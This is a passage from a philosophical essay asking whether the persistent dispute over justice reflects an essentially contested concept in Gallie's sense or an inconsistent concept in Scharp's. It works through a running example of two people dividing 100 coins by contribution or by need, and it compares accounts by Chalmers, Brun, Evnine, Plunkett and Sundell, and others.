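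A different argument avoids the third premise by making the first rule stronger. Suppose every division that matches contribution is just, and no division that gives unequal shares to people with equal needs is just. The 80–20 split is then both just and not just, as a red table both is and is not a "rable". But the stronger rule is much harder to believe. If two burglars divide their loot in proportion to the hours each spent stealing it, someone who denies that this makes the division just does not seem to be using the word in an unusual sense.

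### Reasons that can be outweighed

The contradiction also disappears if the first two premises are pro tanto principles, which count for or against something but can be outweighed. Suppose that matching contribution counts in favour of a division, and so does giving equal shares to people with equal needs. Ana's proposal has the first advantage and Ben's has the second. Even if some division is just, these principles don't imply that Ana must receive two different amounts.

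They might, for example, average the two shares the rules give Ana. If contribution and need have equal weight, she gets 65 coins. If contribution has twice the weight of need, she gets (2 × 80 + 50) ÷ 3, or 70. They can argue about the weights without contradicting themselves, and this remaining dispute is a contest of the kind Gallie described.

A defender of the inconsistency account could object that this repairs the concept instead of describing it. Perhaps people start with two strict rules, discover that they conflict, and only then say that each was meant to have exceptions. Something like this could happen to an individual, such as a child who learns "work hard and you will get your due" and "share equally" and is shocked to discover that she can't always follow both rules.

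But the weaker principles again do better on Scharp's test. "Shares do not always have to match hours worked" and "people with equal needs may sometimes receive different amounts" are ordinary remarks about justice, and neither would normally make a listener ask what the speaker means by "just". A listener would be more likely to ask that of someone who said that neither work nor need could have any bearing on a just division. The principles that do best on the test therefore do not contradict each other.

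Using the derivation to explain why Ana and Ben disagree raises a further difficulty. As Pinder (2019) explains in *Scharp on inconsistent concepts and their engineered replacements*, constitutive principles on Scharp's account are relative to a person, and two people express the same concept only if their words have the same constitutive principles. If Ana treats only the contribution rule as constitutive and Ben treats only the need rule as constitutive, they have different concepts, and each concept is consistent. For a concept of justice to be inconsistent because of these two rules, at least one person has to treat both strict rules as constitutive, so showing that Ana defends one and Ben defends the other does not establish that either has an inconsistent concept.

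### The missing arguments about value

Scharp gives a detailed argument about the concept of truth. His book devotes a chapter to each of three claims that he thinks need separate support: that the concept is inconsistent, that it is responsible for the paradoxes, and that people should replace it for certain purposes. But his 2020 paper, the text of a 2015 lecture, offers no such argument for justice or the other value concepts on his list. As the derivation for Ana and Ben shows, such an argument would have to identify strict principles, show that they belong to the concept, and rule out the reading on which they can be outweighed.

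The paper's closest thing to a worked example of a conflict involving value is an imaginary line of thought about abortion and infanticide, which Scharp does not attribute to anyone. A person believes that killing a zygote is normally permissible and killing an infant is not. She also believes that the zygote and the infant are the same thing, wholly present at each moment of its life, and that having rights is an intrinsic property, meaning one that depends only on what the thing itself is like. She finds it hard to see how the same thing could lack a right to life at one time and have it later. But this is a puzzle and not yet a contradiction, because things can change their intrinsic properties, as a straight iron bar does when it is bent.

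A contradiction is easier to derive for some words that combine description with evaluation. Deigan mentions "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. Suppose that it applies to anyone of German nationality and does not apply to anyone who is not barbarous. Any German who is not barbarous is then both a Boche and not a Boche. There are such Germans, so if these are the word's rules, they conflict with the facts. An evaluative concept could therefore be inconsistent. But people who reject the insult do not feel torn between two respectable principles, as Ben does about the worker and the sleeper.

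A more general argument about moral language comes from moral error theory, the view that moral statements are never true. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Kalf defends a version in which moral statements carry a commitment to a robust kind of categorical normativity, roughly, requirements that apply to people whatever they want. Kalf calls this commitment "non-negotiable" because anyone who denies it is no longer talking about morality. This is close to what Scharp means by constitutive. Kalf argues that no such normativity exists, at least in the actual world.

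If that is right, moral concepts may be inconsistent in Scharp's broad sense, because one of their constitutive principles conflicts with the facts. But Kalf thinks it is highly problematic to argue that the commitment follows from the moral concepts themselves, which is the usual strategy and the one that would best suit Scharp. Even if the argument worked, it would not explain the deadlock between Ana and Ben. It would imply that both their claims about justice are untrue for the same reason, but it would not explain why Ana relies on contribution and Ben on need.

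### Loeb's moral incoherentism

Don Loeb suspects a different contradiction, in what people assume about morality as a whole. According to Sayre-McCord's *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* (2014), Loeb thinks that at least some people use moral words in a way that commits them both to there being objective moral facts and to there being none. Ana might insist that 80–20 is the right division, whatever anyone thinks, and say the next day that justice is only a matter of upbringing. If both remarks reflected what she means by "just", her use of the word would commit her to a contradiction even if she had never met Ben.

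Loeb calls the resulting position moral incoherentism. On this view, moral thought and talk are so incoherent that people who use moral language are not talking about anything, so there are no moral facts for them to describe. Sayre-McCord points out that this could mean either that moral words express a concept that nothing could satisfy, like "round square", or that people use the words too incoherently for them to express any concept. Only the first reading would bring Loeb's view close to Scharp's.

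Loeb thinks that evidence about ordinary speakers should decide whether he is right, and that philosophers have been wrong to treat such evidence as largely irrelevant. He mainly wants psychologists and anthropologists to study people's intuitions, their patterns of thinking and speaking, and the commitments behind their words, including ones they are not aware of, rather than survey people's theories of morality. The studies would compare people within and across cultures and look for conflicts within a single person. According to Sayre-McCord, Loeb is guessing at what they would find.

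Comparing what different people say would not be enough to support that guess. In *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics*, Gill questions the common mid-twentieth-century assumption that ordinary moral language is uniform and determinate enough to show which philosophical account of it is correct. Suppose Ana always treats justice as a matter of objective fact and Ben always treats it as a matter of attitude. Their usage varies, but neither is inconsistent. To find an inconsistent concept, researchers would need evidence that one person's use of a word involves conflicting commitments.

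Sayre-McCord has a different objection. Someone might wonder whether there is an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being, and a friend might then show her compelling evidence that most people nowadays use "God exists" to mean only that there is love and mystery. She would have to express her doubts differently, but the evidence would not resolve them. Sayre-McCord thinks that a theory of moral thought similarly has to fit the people who are genuinely engaged in it, not everyone who uses moral words. Evidence of widespread incoherence might show that fewer people are engaged in moral thought than we assumed.

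Sayre-McCord denies that his objection lets philosophers dismiss every inconvenient speaker as not talking about morality. He replies that philosophers already agree on many central examples of moral thought that any theory has to explain. He concedes that if most people meant something else by "right" and "wrong", the remaining few would have some reason to suspect that their own questions were confused. He also accepts that the evidence could still support some version of incoherentism. His objection therefore shows at most that Loeb needs evidence about a narrower group of people.

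### Is inconsistency a defect?

Even a successful derivation would not answer Deigan's question of why it is bad for a concept to be inconsistent. An inconsistent concept leads people into contradictions, but if its rules and the facts make a sentence both true and false, perhaps people should accept that it is both. For dialetheists, philosophers who think that some contradictions are true, getting rid of the concept might only prevent people from recognising one of these truths.

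Scharp answers that people can assume constitutive principles without giving reasons, but need exceptionally strong reasons to assert a contradiction. An inconsistent concept lets them reason from claims that need no defence to claims that are almost impossible to defend. Scharp compares this to a wormhole, a shortcut between distant parts of space. People can avoid a few of these shortcuts, but if there are many, it becomes unclear which claims need a defence.

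Deigan would like to say that some contradictions may be true but that it is irrational to use concepts that commit us to them. He suggests two possible reasons. Inconsistent concepts may fail to match the structure of the world, as good concepts do, or they may make a person's own view of the world less intelligible. He doesn't think he has established either. We have no guarantee that the world's structure excludes inconsistent concepts, and someone who is happy to accept contradictions may not agree that they make her view less intelligible. Deigan believes that a good explanation exists, but he calls this belief a bet.

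A simpler reason to avoid an inconsistent concept is that it can cause practical problems. If Ana and Ben agreed that the 80–20 split was both just and not just, they would still not know how many coins to hand over. Deigan does not think such problems make the concept itself defective, because an accurate belief can also have bad consequences. But for Ana and Ben's purposes, they may be reason enough to use a different concept.

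### Replacing a concept where it fails

Scharp's case for replacement is practical, because it depends on whether the defect interferes with a particular job. Engineers can keep using Newton's concept of mass to build bridges, since calculations with Einstein's general theory of relativity would take far longer and lead to the same design. But they should not use it to calibrate the atomic clocks on GPS satellites, where the difference between the two theories matters.

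*Could “knows that” be inconsistent?* questions whether people can keep an inconsistent concept so comfortably. Replying to the philosopher Weiner, who thinks the inconsistency of "know" is mostly harmless, it argues that anyone who accepts the inconsistency must accept either that some contradictions are true or an unwelcome account of what it takes to be competent in English. Scharp does not need inconsistency to be harmless in every respect, because he thinks people can rationally keep using a concept they know to be defective. The concept of mass, for example, is useful for building bridges whatever the best theory of its meaning turns out to be.

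Scharp replaces the concept of truth with two concepts. Ascending truth keeps the principle that lets us infer from snow's being white that "Snow is white" is true, and descending truth keeps the principle that allows the reverse inference. The two concepts agree for ordinary sentences but differ for sentences like the liar. Similarly, Ana and Ben could calculate an "earned share" from work alone and a "needs share" from need alone. The two shares are equal when Ana and Ben each work five hours. When Ana works eight hours and Ben works two, Ana can have an earned share of 80 and a needs share of 50 without contradiction.

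Ana and Ben still have to decide how many coins each person gets. Scharp's theory of meaning can use ascending and descending truth side by side, but Ana and Ben can make only one payment. If they agree that wages should follow earned shares, the new words will help them apply that agreement. If they don't agree, they may argue about which share to pay for as long as they argued before.

It may also be harder to decide where replacement is necessary. Physicists can calculate how large an error Newtonian mass produces and whether it matters for a bridge or a satellite. There is no comparable calculation for justice. Ana may say that the word "just" has failed because they could not use it to decide how to divide the coins. On Gallie's view, one of the word's functions is to keep both kinds of claim in the argument, and it may be serving that function well.

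Pinder finds a tension between Scharp's proposal and Scharp's own theory of concepts. To make the new concepts consistent, Scharp has to choose their constitutive principles himself. But according to his theory, whether a principle is constitutive of a word depends on whether denying it makes people question what the speaker means by the word, and a definition can't settle that. Ana might define an earned share as depending only on hours worked. If Ben then says that an hour spent chatting earns nothing, and Ana argues with him without wondering what he means by "earned share", her definition is not constitutive. Pinder thinks Scharp can solve the problem by revising his account of concepts.

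Scharp is also uneasy about some motives for replacement. In his imaginary example about abortion, the person could remove her difficulty by choosing new concepts of time, persistence or rights. This would protect her moral commitments, but it might not give her a reason to think the new concepts were better. Scharp hasn't settled on an answer. He is inclined to let people try many projects, though he would object to one that promoted confusion or inconsistency for political gain. Ana has a similar motive, since she would gain 30 coins by persuading Ben to replace "just" with "earned share".

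## Whether the disputants share one concept

Gallie's and Scharp's explanations both work only if Ana and Ben have the same concept of justice. But Ana might use "just" to mean "according to work" while Ben uses it to mean "according to need". Each would then have a good concept, and the only problem would be that they use the same word for both.

### Two concepts under one word

The philosopher Ernest Gellner suspected that "no such general differential is available" for separating contested concepts from confused ones (quoted in Evnine 2014, *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*). John Gray, also a philosopher, could not see how to tell whether a word stands for one contested concept or conceals several different ones.

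A dilemma that Evnine discusses strengthens their doubt. Suppose a concept's content determines which concept it is. If Ana and Ben agree about the content of justice, they must be disputing something other than the concept itself, such as how to apply it. If they disagree about its content, they have different concepts, and there is no single concept for them to dispute. Pennanen calls this the unity problem and considers it difficult to solve.

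One response is to accept the first half of the dilemma. Ana and Ben could share the concept of justice and disagree about the coins, as people who share the concept of murder disagree about O. J. Simpson. But someone who calls an innocent man a murderer has misapplied the word, whereas Gallie wanted to say that Ana and Ben both use "just" properly. Pennanen points out that Frege, for one, required a concept to determine whether any given object falls under it. If the concept of justice did that for every division of the coins, two conflicting uses of "just" could not both be proper.

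The doubt is a weaker criticism of Gallie than it looks, because neither Gellner nor Gray used the test he offered, a shared exemplar. Gellner rejected that condition, and Evnine notes that Gray did not mention it. But the doubt still applies where there is no obvious exemplar, as with Ana and Ben, and those cases need another test.

### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers proposes a test for verbal disputes that doesn't require a theory of meaning. The parties stop using the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms, and try to state a disagreement that is part of the original one. Roughly, this means that if they were reasonable and settled the new disagreement either way, they would settle the old one too. If they find such a disagreement and it is not itself verbal, they were arguing about more than a word. If they find none, their dispute was probably verbal.

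Two philosophers may disagree about whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did. If they stop using the term "free will", they may find that they still disagree about whether such people could be morally responsible. Or they may agree that such people would be responsible to some degree, but not enough to deserve punishment for its own sake, and disagree only about whether to call this much responsibility "free will". A dispute over the same sentence can therefore be substantive between one pair of people and verbal between another.

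Chalmers recommends giving each side's definition its own label when a question has the form "What is X?" Ana and Ben did this with "contribution-just" and "need-just", and still disagreed about who ought to get the coins.

But they might mean different things by "ought" as well, so suppose they ban that too, together with "deserve", "owe" and "fair". Now they cannot state any disagreement, because they agree about the hours, the needs and what each of them would do with the money. When this happens with a word like "planet", Chalmers concludes that the dispute was verbal, and that astronomers arguing about Pluto were deciding how best to use the word. He doesn't conclude this about "ought", because the parties may just lack the words to express their disagreement. If a language had only one moral word and its speakers banned it, they might still have a moral disagreement that they could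 no longer express.

Chalmers calls a dispute bedrock if it is substantive and nobody can explain in more basic terms what is at issue. He thinks some disputes about what people ought to do are bedrock, but that few words other than "ought" can produce such disputes. Two people who agree on everything else about a vehicle, for example, cannot have a bedrock dispute about whether it is a car.

In both a bedrock dispute and a verbal one, the disputants eventually have no other words in which to state their disagreement, so the method alone cannot distinguish them. Chalmers doesn't claim that it is a mechanical procedure. He also admits that he has no conclusive argument against someone who thinks moral words are interconnected and none is more basic than the rest. Still, his verdict on Ana and Ben is the more plausible one. James's friends could settle their whole dispute about the squirrel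 by choosing a meaning for "going round", but no choice of meaning for "ought" would tell Ana and Ben how to divide the coins.

The test is less helpful for showing that they share a concept of justice. Without the word "just", they still disagreed about what ought to happen, which is evidence mainly that they share the concept *ought*. Suppose Ana says that she ought to let Ben have 50 coins out of kindness, although it would be just to keep 80 for herself. Ben agrees that he ought to get 50, but says that justice requires it. This could be a dispute about a word. But if Ben thinks he is entitled to demand the 50 coins and Ana thinks he should thank her for them, they still disagree about something that people normally use the word "just" to argue about.

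Chalmers expects most philosophical words to be associated with several useful concepts, none of which has a better claim to the word than the others. He wants philosophers to spend less time asking what justice or free will really is, and more time asking what they need such a concept for and which concepts would serve that purpose. On this view, Gellner and Gray were right to be suspicious, even if Ana and Ben turn out to have a real disagreement.

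### A common core

Rawls thought that people with rival conceptions of justice share a concept because they accept the same core, that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Brun grants that this account works in simple cases, such as a debate about who should be able to vote. The disputants agree that people are enfranchised if they have the right to vote in the relevant elections, but disagree about the principles for granting that right, such as how old a voter must be or whether residence should count. They all know what "enfranchised" means, so they are not talking past each other.

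Other debates fit the pattern badly. Sometimes the supposed core only defines a wider category. Two theorists might agree about what democracy in general is but then discuss different things, one direct democracy and the other representative democracy. Sometimes the core is itself in dispute, as Swanton argued is true of freedom. Some theorists think it is enough to say that a person is free, while others think we must add what she is free from, or both what she is free from and what she is free to do. Because they disagree about how many elements the formula for freedom has, they cannot all be filling in the same formula.

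Brun also observes that theorists often arrive at a core only by developing their own theory, which may influence the result. Rawls presented his formula as a description of the concept of justice. The philosophers Flew and Matson objected that justice traditionally means giving people their due. Brun reads the formula as a proposal about how to use the word, because he thinks it would be uncharitable to conclude that Rawls had tried to describe the traditional concept and failed. Flew and Matson could respond with their own proposal, and the two sides could argue sensibly without sharing a core. So anyone who claims to have found a core has to show that rival theorists accept it too, which Brun thinks they rarely do.

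Ana and Ben can accept either formula because "due" is almost as open as "just". Ana thinks 80 coins are her due, and Ben thinks 50 are his. A gambler collecting a bet and a man seeking revenge might also say that they want only what is due to them. A core that everyone accepts may therefore be too thin to show that everyone is discussing the same thing.

### A shared starting point

Brun's alternative is reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described for logic and Rawls applied to justice. A person starts with her commitments, such as the belief that religious intolerance is unjust, and looks for a systematic theory that accounts for them. Her theory will probably conflict with some of them, so she adjusts the theory or the commitments until they agree.

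Two restrictions prevent her from reaching agreement too easily. First, she can't abandon her firmest commitments without explanation, because she would then be changing the subject. Rawls made this kind of complaint when he denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a principle of justice. Second, her theory has to serve her purpose, perhaps by being simple, exact or easy to apply.

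According to Brun, the parties must share enough commitments before they begin to theorise, but they don't need a common definition. He adapts a standard from Carnap to say how much is enough. Ben's use of "just" is practically clear to Ana if she can correctly predict what he will say in most simple, ordinary cases. She knows he will call it unjust for a bully to take all 100 coins, and just to split them evenly between people who each worked five hours. He can predict her verdicts equally well, and they agree on these cases. That is enough for them to argue about the 80–20 split without talking past each other, although neither could define "just".

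Their views may then diverge. Ana might keep her contribution rule and decide that paying the sick worker more would be charity, not justice, while Ben might keep his need rule and conclude that the man asleep under the tree should get an equal share after all. Brun points out that people can reach different theories even from the same commitments, aims and background beliefs. They may deal with conflicts in a different order, or differ over how many of their original judgements to give up for a simpler theory. Each may then have to admit that the other's position is as well justified as their own. This explains better than Gallie did how both sides in an endless dispute can have respectable arguments.

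Brun considers the objection that agreement about examples depends on agreement about other words. Two people who say that Macedonia is democratic may be talking about different places: the country now named North Macedonia and a region of Greece. So they also need to share enough commitments about Macedonia, and the same question arises for those commitments. Brun accepts this, and thinks that beliefs come in large groups. He also thinks the problem is worse for defenders of a common core, who have to show that people share every notion in the definition.

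Brun uses "concept" for a term together with the rules for its use. By the time Ana and Ben have worked out their theories, they follow different rules and so have different concepts. Brun thinks it would then be inappropriate to describe them as contesting the same concept. They can still argue sensibly, and Brun's explanation of their dispute does not require a shared concept. This is awkward for Gallie, who claimed that the dispute belongs to the proper use of a single concept.

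### Heirs of one tradition

Evnine rejects the assumption that people must agree about some content to disagree about the same thing. Something outside their heads could determine what they are talking about. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke defended this view, known as semantic externalism, for words such as "water" and "tiger". Evnine thinks Gallie had a similar idea more than a decade earlier.

On Putnam's account, people attached the word "water" to samples of the liquid around them, and the word refers to whatever is of the same kind as those samples. Speakers did not have to know that this was H2O. Someone who believes that water is an element and someone who believes that it is a compound are therefore talking about the same substance, and one of them is wrong. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different composition,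 XYZ. He concluded that this liquid is not water.

In Evnine's view, "Christianity" also refers by way of an original, but here the original is an early stage of a tradition, including the Bible, the life of Jesus, the apostles, and early rituals and institutions. Something counts as Christianity today if it is the heir of that early stage. In an example that Evnine admits is oversimplified, the Christian Right in the United States finds the essence of Christianity in self-reliance and punishment, while the Christian Left finds it in charity and forgiveness, and they emphasise different parts of the Bible. They can't settle the dispute by taking separate names, because each claims to be the true continuation of the same tradition.

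"Water" is different. Ice is H2O but not a drinkable liquid, while the liquid on Twin Earth is drinkable but not H2O. People who argued over which of the two was really the same kind of thing as the original samples could introduce two words and stop arguing. Evnine says there is no contest over inheritance in such cases because a community of believers cares about its relation to the past and water does not.

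Evnine uses a thought experiment about a person who splits into two, each with all the original's memories, to explain what the two groups of Christians are competing for. David Lewis held that there were two people all along, who shared their early life as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. Likewise, both groups can belong to traditions that include the early church, so they need not fight over whose tradition includes it. But just as the two people still have to decide who keeps the original's job and bank account, the two groups still have to decide who may claim the name, the institutions and the authority of history.

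When two children both claim their parents' cow, a court can decide who inherits it. Religious and artistic traditions have no such court, and Evnine concludes that there is no objective answer to who the rightful heir is. A historian might still weaken one group's claim by showing that early Christians paid little attention to the teaching on which the group bases it. This fits Gallie's description of disputes in which reasons have force but cannot settle the matter.

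Gellner thought that how a concept works now is logically independent of its history. He asked whether relations between the churches would have been any different if research had shown that Christ never existed. Evnine replies that the exemplar was never a single person, and that stories about Jesus could play the same part in the tradition as a real Jesus. He accepts that whether a term is essentially contested depends on historical facts that its users may not know. He sees nothing wrong with that, since people can use the word "water" correctly without knowing any chemistry.

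Evnine's solution to the unity problem works well for Christianity, but it changes Gallie's theory. On his account the parties contest a piece of history, and he says that Gallie would have done better to speak of "terms for endemically contested entities". Such contests are not strictly essential either, because a tradition could happen to have only one claimant. Gallie's last condition also suggests that the parties can regard their rivalry as good for the tradition. Evnine doubts that they can often do so without some pretence, since Christians have burnt and tortured one another over the inheritance.

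### Whether justice has an exemplar

Evnine does not think social justice, freedom or power is a contested concept of this kind. Democracy might qualify if the word refers to a historical movement, as Gallie's frequent use of a capital D suggests, but not if it refers to a political idea.

Gallie found both merit and co-operation in the Gospels, but people who have never heard of the Gospels can have the same argument about the coins as Ana and Ben. This counts against treating Ana and Ben as rival heirs to the Gospels. It is also unclear what authority any exemplar of justice could have. Ana could say, without sounding strange, that every society so far has divided its wealth unjustly, whereas it would be very strange to say that nothing about Jesus or the early church was Christian.

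Suppose Ana and Ben share an exemplar, the founders of their co-operative, who paid members by the hour but also kept a fund for those in need. Each claims to continue the founders' work, Ana by defending hourly pay and Ben by defending the fund. Ana might win this dispute by finding letters in which the founders call the fund a temporary measure. Ben could accept the letters as genuine and reply that the founders were unjust. He would have lost the argument about who continues the founders' work but not the argument about justice, so these must be different arguments.

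If that is right, justice, one of Gallie's four examples, fails the condition he introduced to distinguish essentially contested concepts from confused ones. His defenders could exempt justice from the condition, but they would then need another answer to Gellner and Gray.

### Arguing about how to use a word

Ana and Ben may not need to share a concept to disagree. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) reject the argument that if two people genuinely disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. They find this argument throughout the literature on value, including in Ronald Dworkin's work.

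Their best-known example comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, though they reject its stereotype of native peoples. A missionary visits an island where people use "good" as he does, to praise others, but apply it to fierce fighters and not to the meek. Hare thought the missionary and the islanders clearly disagree, and concluded that "good" means the same to all of them.

Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can disagree even when what each literally says is true. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton and another says no, it has two. On a familiar account of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both statements are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one. According to Plunkett and Sundell, a disagreement requires two people to accept things that one person could not rationally accept together, but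 the two people don't have to express those things literally.

People can also disagree by using one word in two ways. Oscar and Callie have both just tasted the chilli they are cooking. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but each is using "spicy" with a different threshold and pressing the other to accept it. This matters to them because cooks are less likely to add more spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people argue about how to use a word by using it in competing ways. They give a similar account of people who know all about the racehorse Secretariat's speed, strength and victories but disagree over whether he was an athlete.

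Ana and Ben could likewise be disagreeing about what "just" should mean. If Ana uses it to mean "according to work" and Ben uses it to mean "according to need", each speaks truly about their own proposal. Which meaning they settle on still matters, because people usually feel some pressure to do what they have agreed to call just.

The account is plausible for Ana and Ben as long as they both use "just" to guide the same decision, even if they mean different things by it. If Ana offered to call the even split "just" on the condition that she keep 80 coins, Ben would hardly think he had won. This may suggest that he cares about the coins and not the word, but Ana's offer would separate the word from its usual effect on what people do. Oscar and Callie would also lose interest in "spicy" if it made no difference to the seasoning.

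It is harder to see how the account could cover every moral word. If Ana and Ben are negotiating how they *should* use "just", but also mean different things by "should", it is unclear what question they are negotiating. Plunkett and Sundell recognise that basic terms such as "ought" and "good" give rise to objections to their view, and these are the terms at which Chalmers's test stopped. They claim only that their analysis is always a serious candidate for a moral or evaluative dispute, not that it is mandatory for any particular kind.

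Even this modest claim matters for Gallie and Scharp, because it means that a genuine disagreement does not show that the disputants share a concept. It is a bigger problem for Scharp's account, because Ana and Ben could contest the use of a word in something like Gallie's way even if each had a separate, consistent concept.

### Scientists and true scientists

Psychological experiments suggest another way people could apply a single concept differently. Pennanen describes five experiments that Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman reported in 2013. In one, participants rated how natural or weird it sounded to say "That is a good x" and "That is a true x", with different words in place of "x". For words such as "scientist", "friend" and "mother", both sentences sounded natural. For control words such as "welder", only the first did. Pennanen lists 20 concepts in the first group,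 including *artist*, *poem* and *rock music*, and 21 controls, including *baker*, *chair* and *second cousin*.

In other tests, participants considered whether someone could be a scientist in one sense but not in another, sometimes after reading about the person's motives and abilities. If a woman runs experiments for a living but doesn't care whether her results are true, we might say that she is clearly a scientist in a sense, but that when we think about what it really means to be a scientist, she isn't one. We might say the reverse about an amateur who carefully tests her ideas but has never worked in a laboratory.

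Knobe, Prasada and Newman called concepts that allow both judgements dual character concepts. Such a concept has one set of criteria based on concrete features and another based on an abstract value. The features belong together because they all realise that value. Rock music, for example, has features such as amplified guitars, and Pennanen suggests rebelliousness as one of its values.

Later researchers found similar patterns in other concepts. Work on social roles by Leslie (2015) and by Del Pinal and Reuter (2017) suggests that people apply "true" to an idealised version of a role, so that a true parent does more than have children. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) asked people about the liquid on Twin Earth. Participants agreed that it is water in a sense, but also that ultimately it is not truly water. Putnam had reported only the second judgement. If ordinary speakers make both, "water"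 is a less simple model for "Christianity" than Evnine assumes when he compares them.

Pennanen argues that essentially contested concepts share this dual structure. In Gallie's championship, supporters distinguish the effective champions from the true champions. Someone can likewise say that Ashby and Barton are both democracies in a clear sense, but that only one is a true democracy. The parties would then share a concept because they accept the same descriptive criteria, and they would dispute which town best realises the value behind the concept.

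This doesn't remove the unity problem, as Pennanen acknowledges. If one person applies the descriptive criteria and another the value, they can end their dispute by pointing out the difference. If they disagree about the value itself, they are disputing what was supposed to give them a shared concept.

Pennanen thinks people may still treat the concept as a single concept because they believe a deeper value lies behind its examples. This gives him an answer to Gellner, who accused Gallie of imagining a perfectly definite concept "hidden away in some Platonic heaven". People can believe in such a value, and argue accordingly, whether or not it exists. Pennanen concedes that this does not show their arguments are rational. Scharp could also accept Pennanen's explanation, since he doubts that justice exists.

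Neither justice nor democracy is on Pennanen's list of the concepts tested in 2013. The two senses of "democracy" are easy to hear in the remark that a state with a parliament and regular elections is not truly a democracy. Two such senses are harder to find for "just", because it is unclear which plain features would make a division just in the merely descriptive sense. Ben might have called the 80–20 split just on paper if he and Ana had signed a contract for hourly pay, but they agreed only to divide the money justly.

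## How to tell a contested concept from an inconsistent one

Suppose Ana and Ben do share a concept of justice. We cannot tell from the length of their argument whether that concept is contested or inconsistent, so we need other evidence.

Five tests can help distinguish a contested concept from an inconsistent one. Three come from the literature. Scharp derives a contradiction to show that truth is inconsistent, and he uses people's reactions to a rejected principle to decide what belongs to a concept. Gallie added his last two conditions to tell contested concepts from confused ones. The other two are inferences from the two accounts, and neither philosopher presents them as tests.

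| Test | Origin | If the concept is contested | If the concept is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Scharp | Every attempted contradiction needs a premise that competent users are free to reject | A contradiction follows from principles that users may take for granted |
| One speaker or many | Inference | Each person can hold a consistent ranking that others reject | One person's own principles clash |
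| Strict or pro tanto | Inference | Other considerations can outweigh each principle | At least some principles allow no outweighing |
| Rejection | Scharp | People can reject a rival's criterion without seeming to change the subject | Rejecting one of the clashing principles makes listeners wonder what the speaker means |
| Conditions VI and VII | Gallie | The parties share an exemplar, and their rivalry plausibly sustains it | No definite prediction |

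### Deriving a contradiction

The liar sentence clearly passes the derivation test for inconsistency. If L is the sentence "L is not true", two ordinary principles about truth imply that L both is and is not true. The test has not yet shown that justice is inconsistent. The derivation for Ana and Ben requires either a guarantee that some division is just or an implausibly strong rule about contribution, and competent speakers can reject both.

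The test should be whether people may assume the principles without argument until a problem arises, not whether every competent user believes them. Logicians who have studied the liar paradox often give up one of the principles for truth. Scharp reports that those who keep only one usually keep the principle that if "Snow is white" is true, then snow is white. The reverse principle makes it very hard to avoid calling the liar sentence true. These logicians are competent users of "true", so if the test required unanimous belief, truth would pass as consistent.

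Even a successful derivation of a contradiction may not show which concept is at fault. The liar reasoning also relies on "if" and "not", and some logicians keep both principles about truth by changing the rules for these words. Scharp agrees that someone could accept that the principles conflict without blaming the concept of truth, but he argues separately that blaming it explains the paradoxes better than blaming a long list of logical words. Someone who derived a contradiction about justice would likewise have to show that it did not come from a faulty idea of, say, equal need.

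Failing to derive a contradiction from a concept's principles is weaker evidence than deriving one. People could use "rable" for years without meeting a red table, and philosophers may yet find principles of justice that conflict in some case nobody has considered. Until they do, anyone who calls justice inconsistent has to say which principles conflict.

### One person or two

A person reasoning alone can derive the contradiction in the liar paradox. If Ana divided the coins alone, she would give herself 80, and her view that contribution comes first would not also require her to take 50. Ben would divide them equally, also without contradiction. The conflict arises only between their views, which suggests that the concept is contested rather than inconsistent.

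This test extends Loeb's proposal to look for conflicts within a single person. It is harder to apply than it looks. The examples of the sleeper and the sick worker showed that Ana and Ben each feel some attraction to the other's view, which might seem to mean that each of them has both clashing rules.

But Gallie's account also predicts this unease, since a superb performance by one team can shake even another team's firm supporters. So a person drawn to both sides may have an inconsistent concept or may simply be undecided.

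A better test is whether a speaker still has a problem after ranking the principles. Ben can decide that need matters more while granting that Ana's six extra hours count for something, and he then has a view he can state and act on. Ranking helps less with truth. Suppose a logician keeps only the principle that if a sentence is true, then things are as it says. Applied to L, this gives "If L is true, then L is not true", which is equivalent to "L is not true", which is L itself. She does not want to call L true, so she seems forced to say that part of her own theory is not true. Scharp calls this self-refutation. Choosing between the original two principles was not enough to avoid it, but she can escape by also giving up the assumption that valid reasoning always preserves truth, as Scharp does.

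Scharp also predicts that when linguists study "true" closely, they will find that even people's most confident judgements are inconsistent, and that no obvious hidden variable explains the inconsistency away. The hidden variable in "It is raining" is location, so one person can say it and another can deny it without conflict if they are in different cities. With justice, an obvious candidate is the weights people give to work and need, since one set of weights yields 80–20 and another yields 50–50. Unlike the people in different cities, Ana and Ben would not accept that they are both right, so the weights may not be part of what "just" means, but they still show that each view is consistent.

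The test can also mislead if we combine the views of a whole community. If we put Ana's rule and Ben's rule into one list and call it "our concept of justice", the list will be inconsistent even if nobody accepts all of it. Scharp starts with individuals. He compares a community's shared concepts to a flock of birds, in which each bird keeps adjusting its course to stay near the others.

### Strict rules and reasons that can be outweighed

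Ana and Ben can find out how strict their rules are by changing the numbers. Suppose Ben had worked for only one minute. If he no longer thinks that justice entitles him to 50 coins, then he accepts that a large enough difference in work can outweigh equal need. Or suppose he had worked his two hours but would go hungry with fewer than 30 coins. If Ana thinks that justice, and not just kindness, requires her to give him 30, then she accepts that need can outweigh contribution.

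If both change their answers, they are treating the principles as pro tanto and can disagree about the weights without contradiction, as we would expect on Gallie's account. If neither does, their rules may be strict. But each person would still have only one strict rule, and the concept is inconsistent only if a single person has at least two that clash.

The principles behind the liar paradox are strict. If snow is white, then "Snow is white" is true, whereas hours of work might only count in favour of higher pay. Philosophers can try to make exceptions for sentences like L, but their solutions tend to produce new paradoxes, called revenge paradoxes. Scharp gives the example of a theorist who accepts that her own theory of truth is not true. She still needs a word, such as "right", for what makes it better than its rivals. Someone can then construct a theory whose only claim is that it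 is itself not right, and the original problem returns. Once Ana and Ben treat work and need as reasons to weigh, by contrast, they still have a hard choice but no new contradiction.

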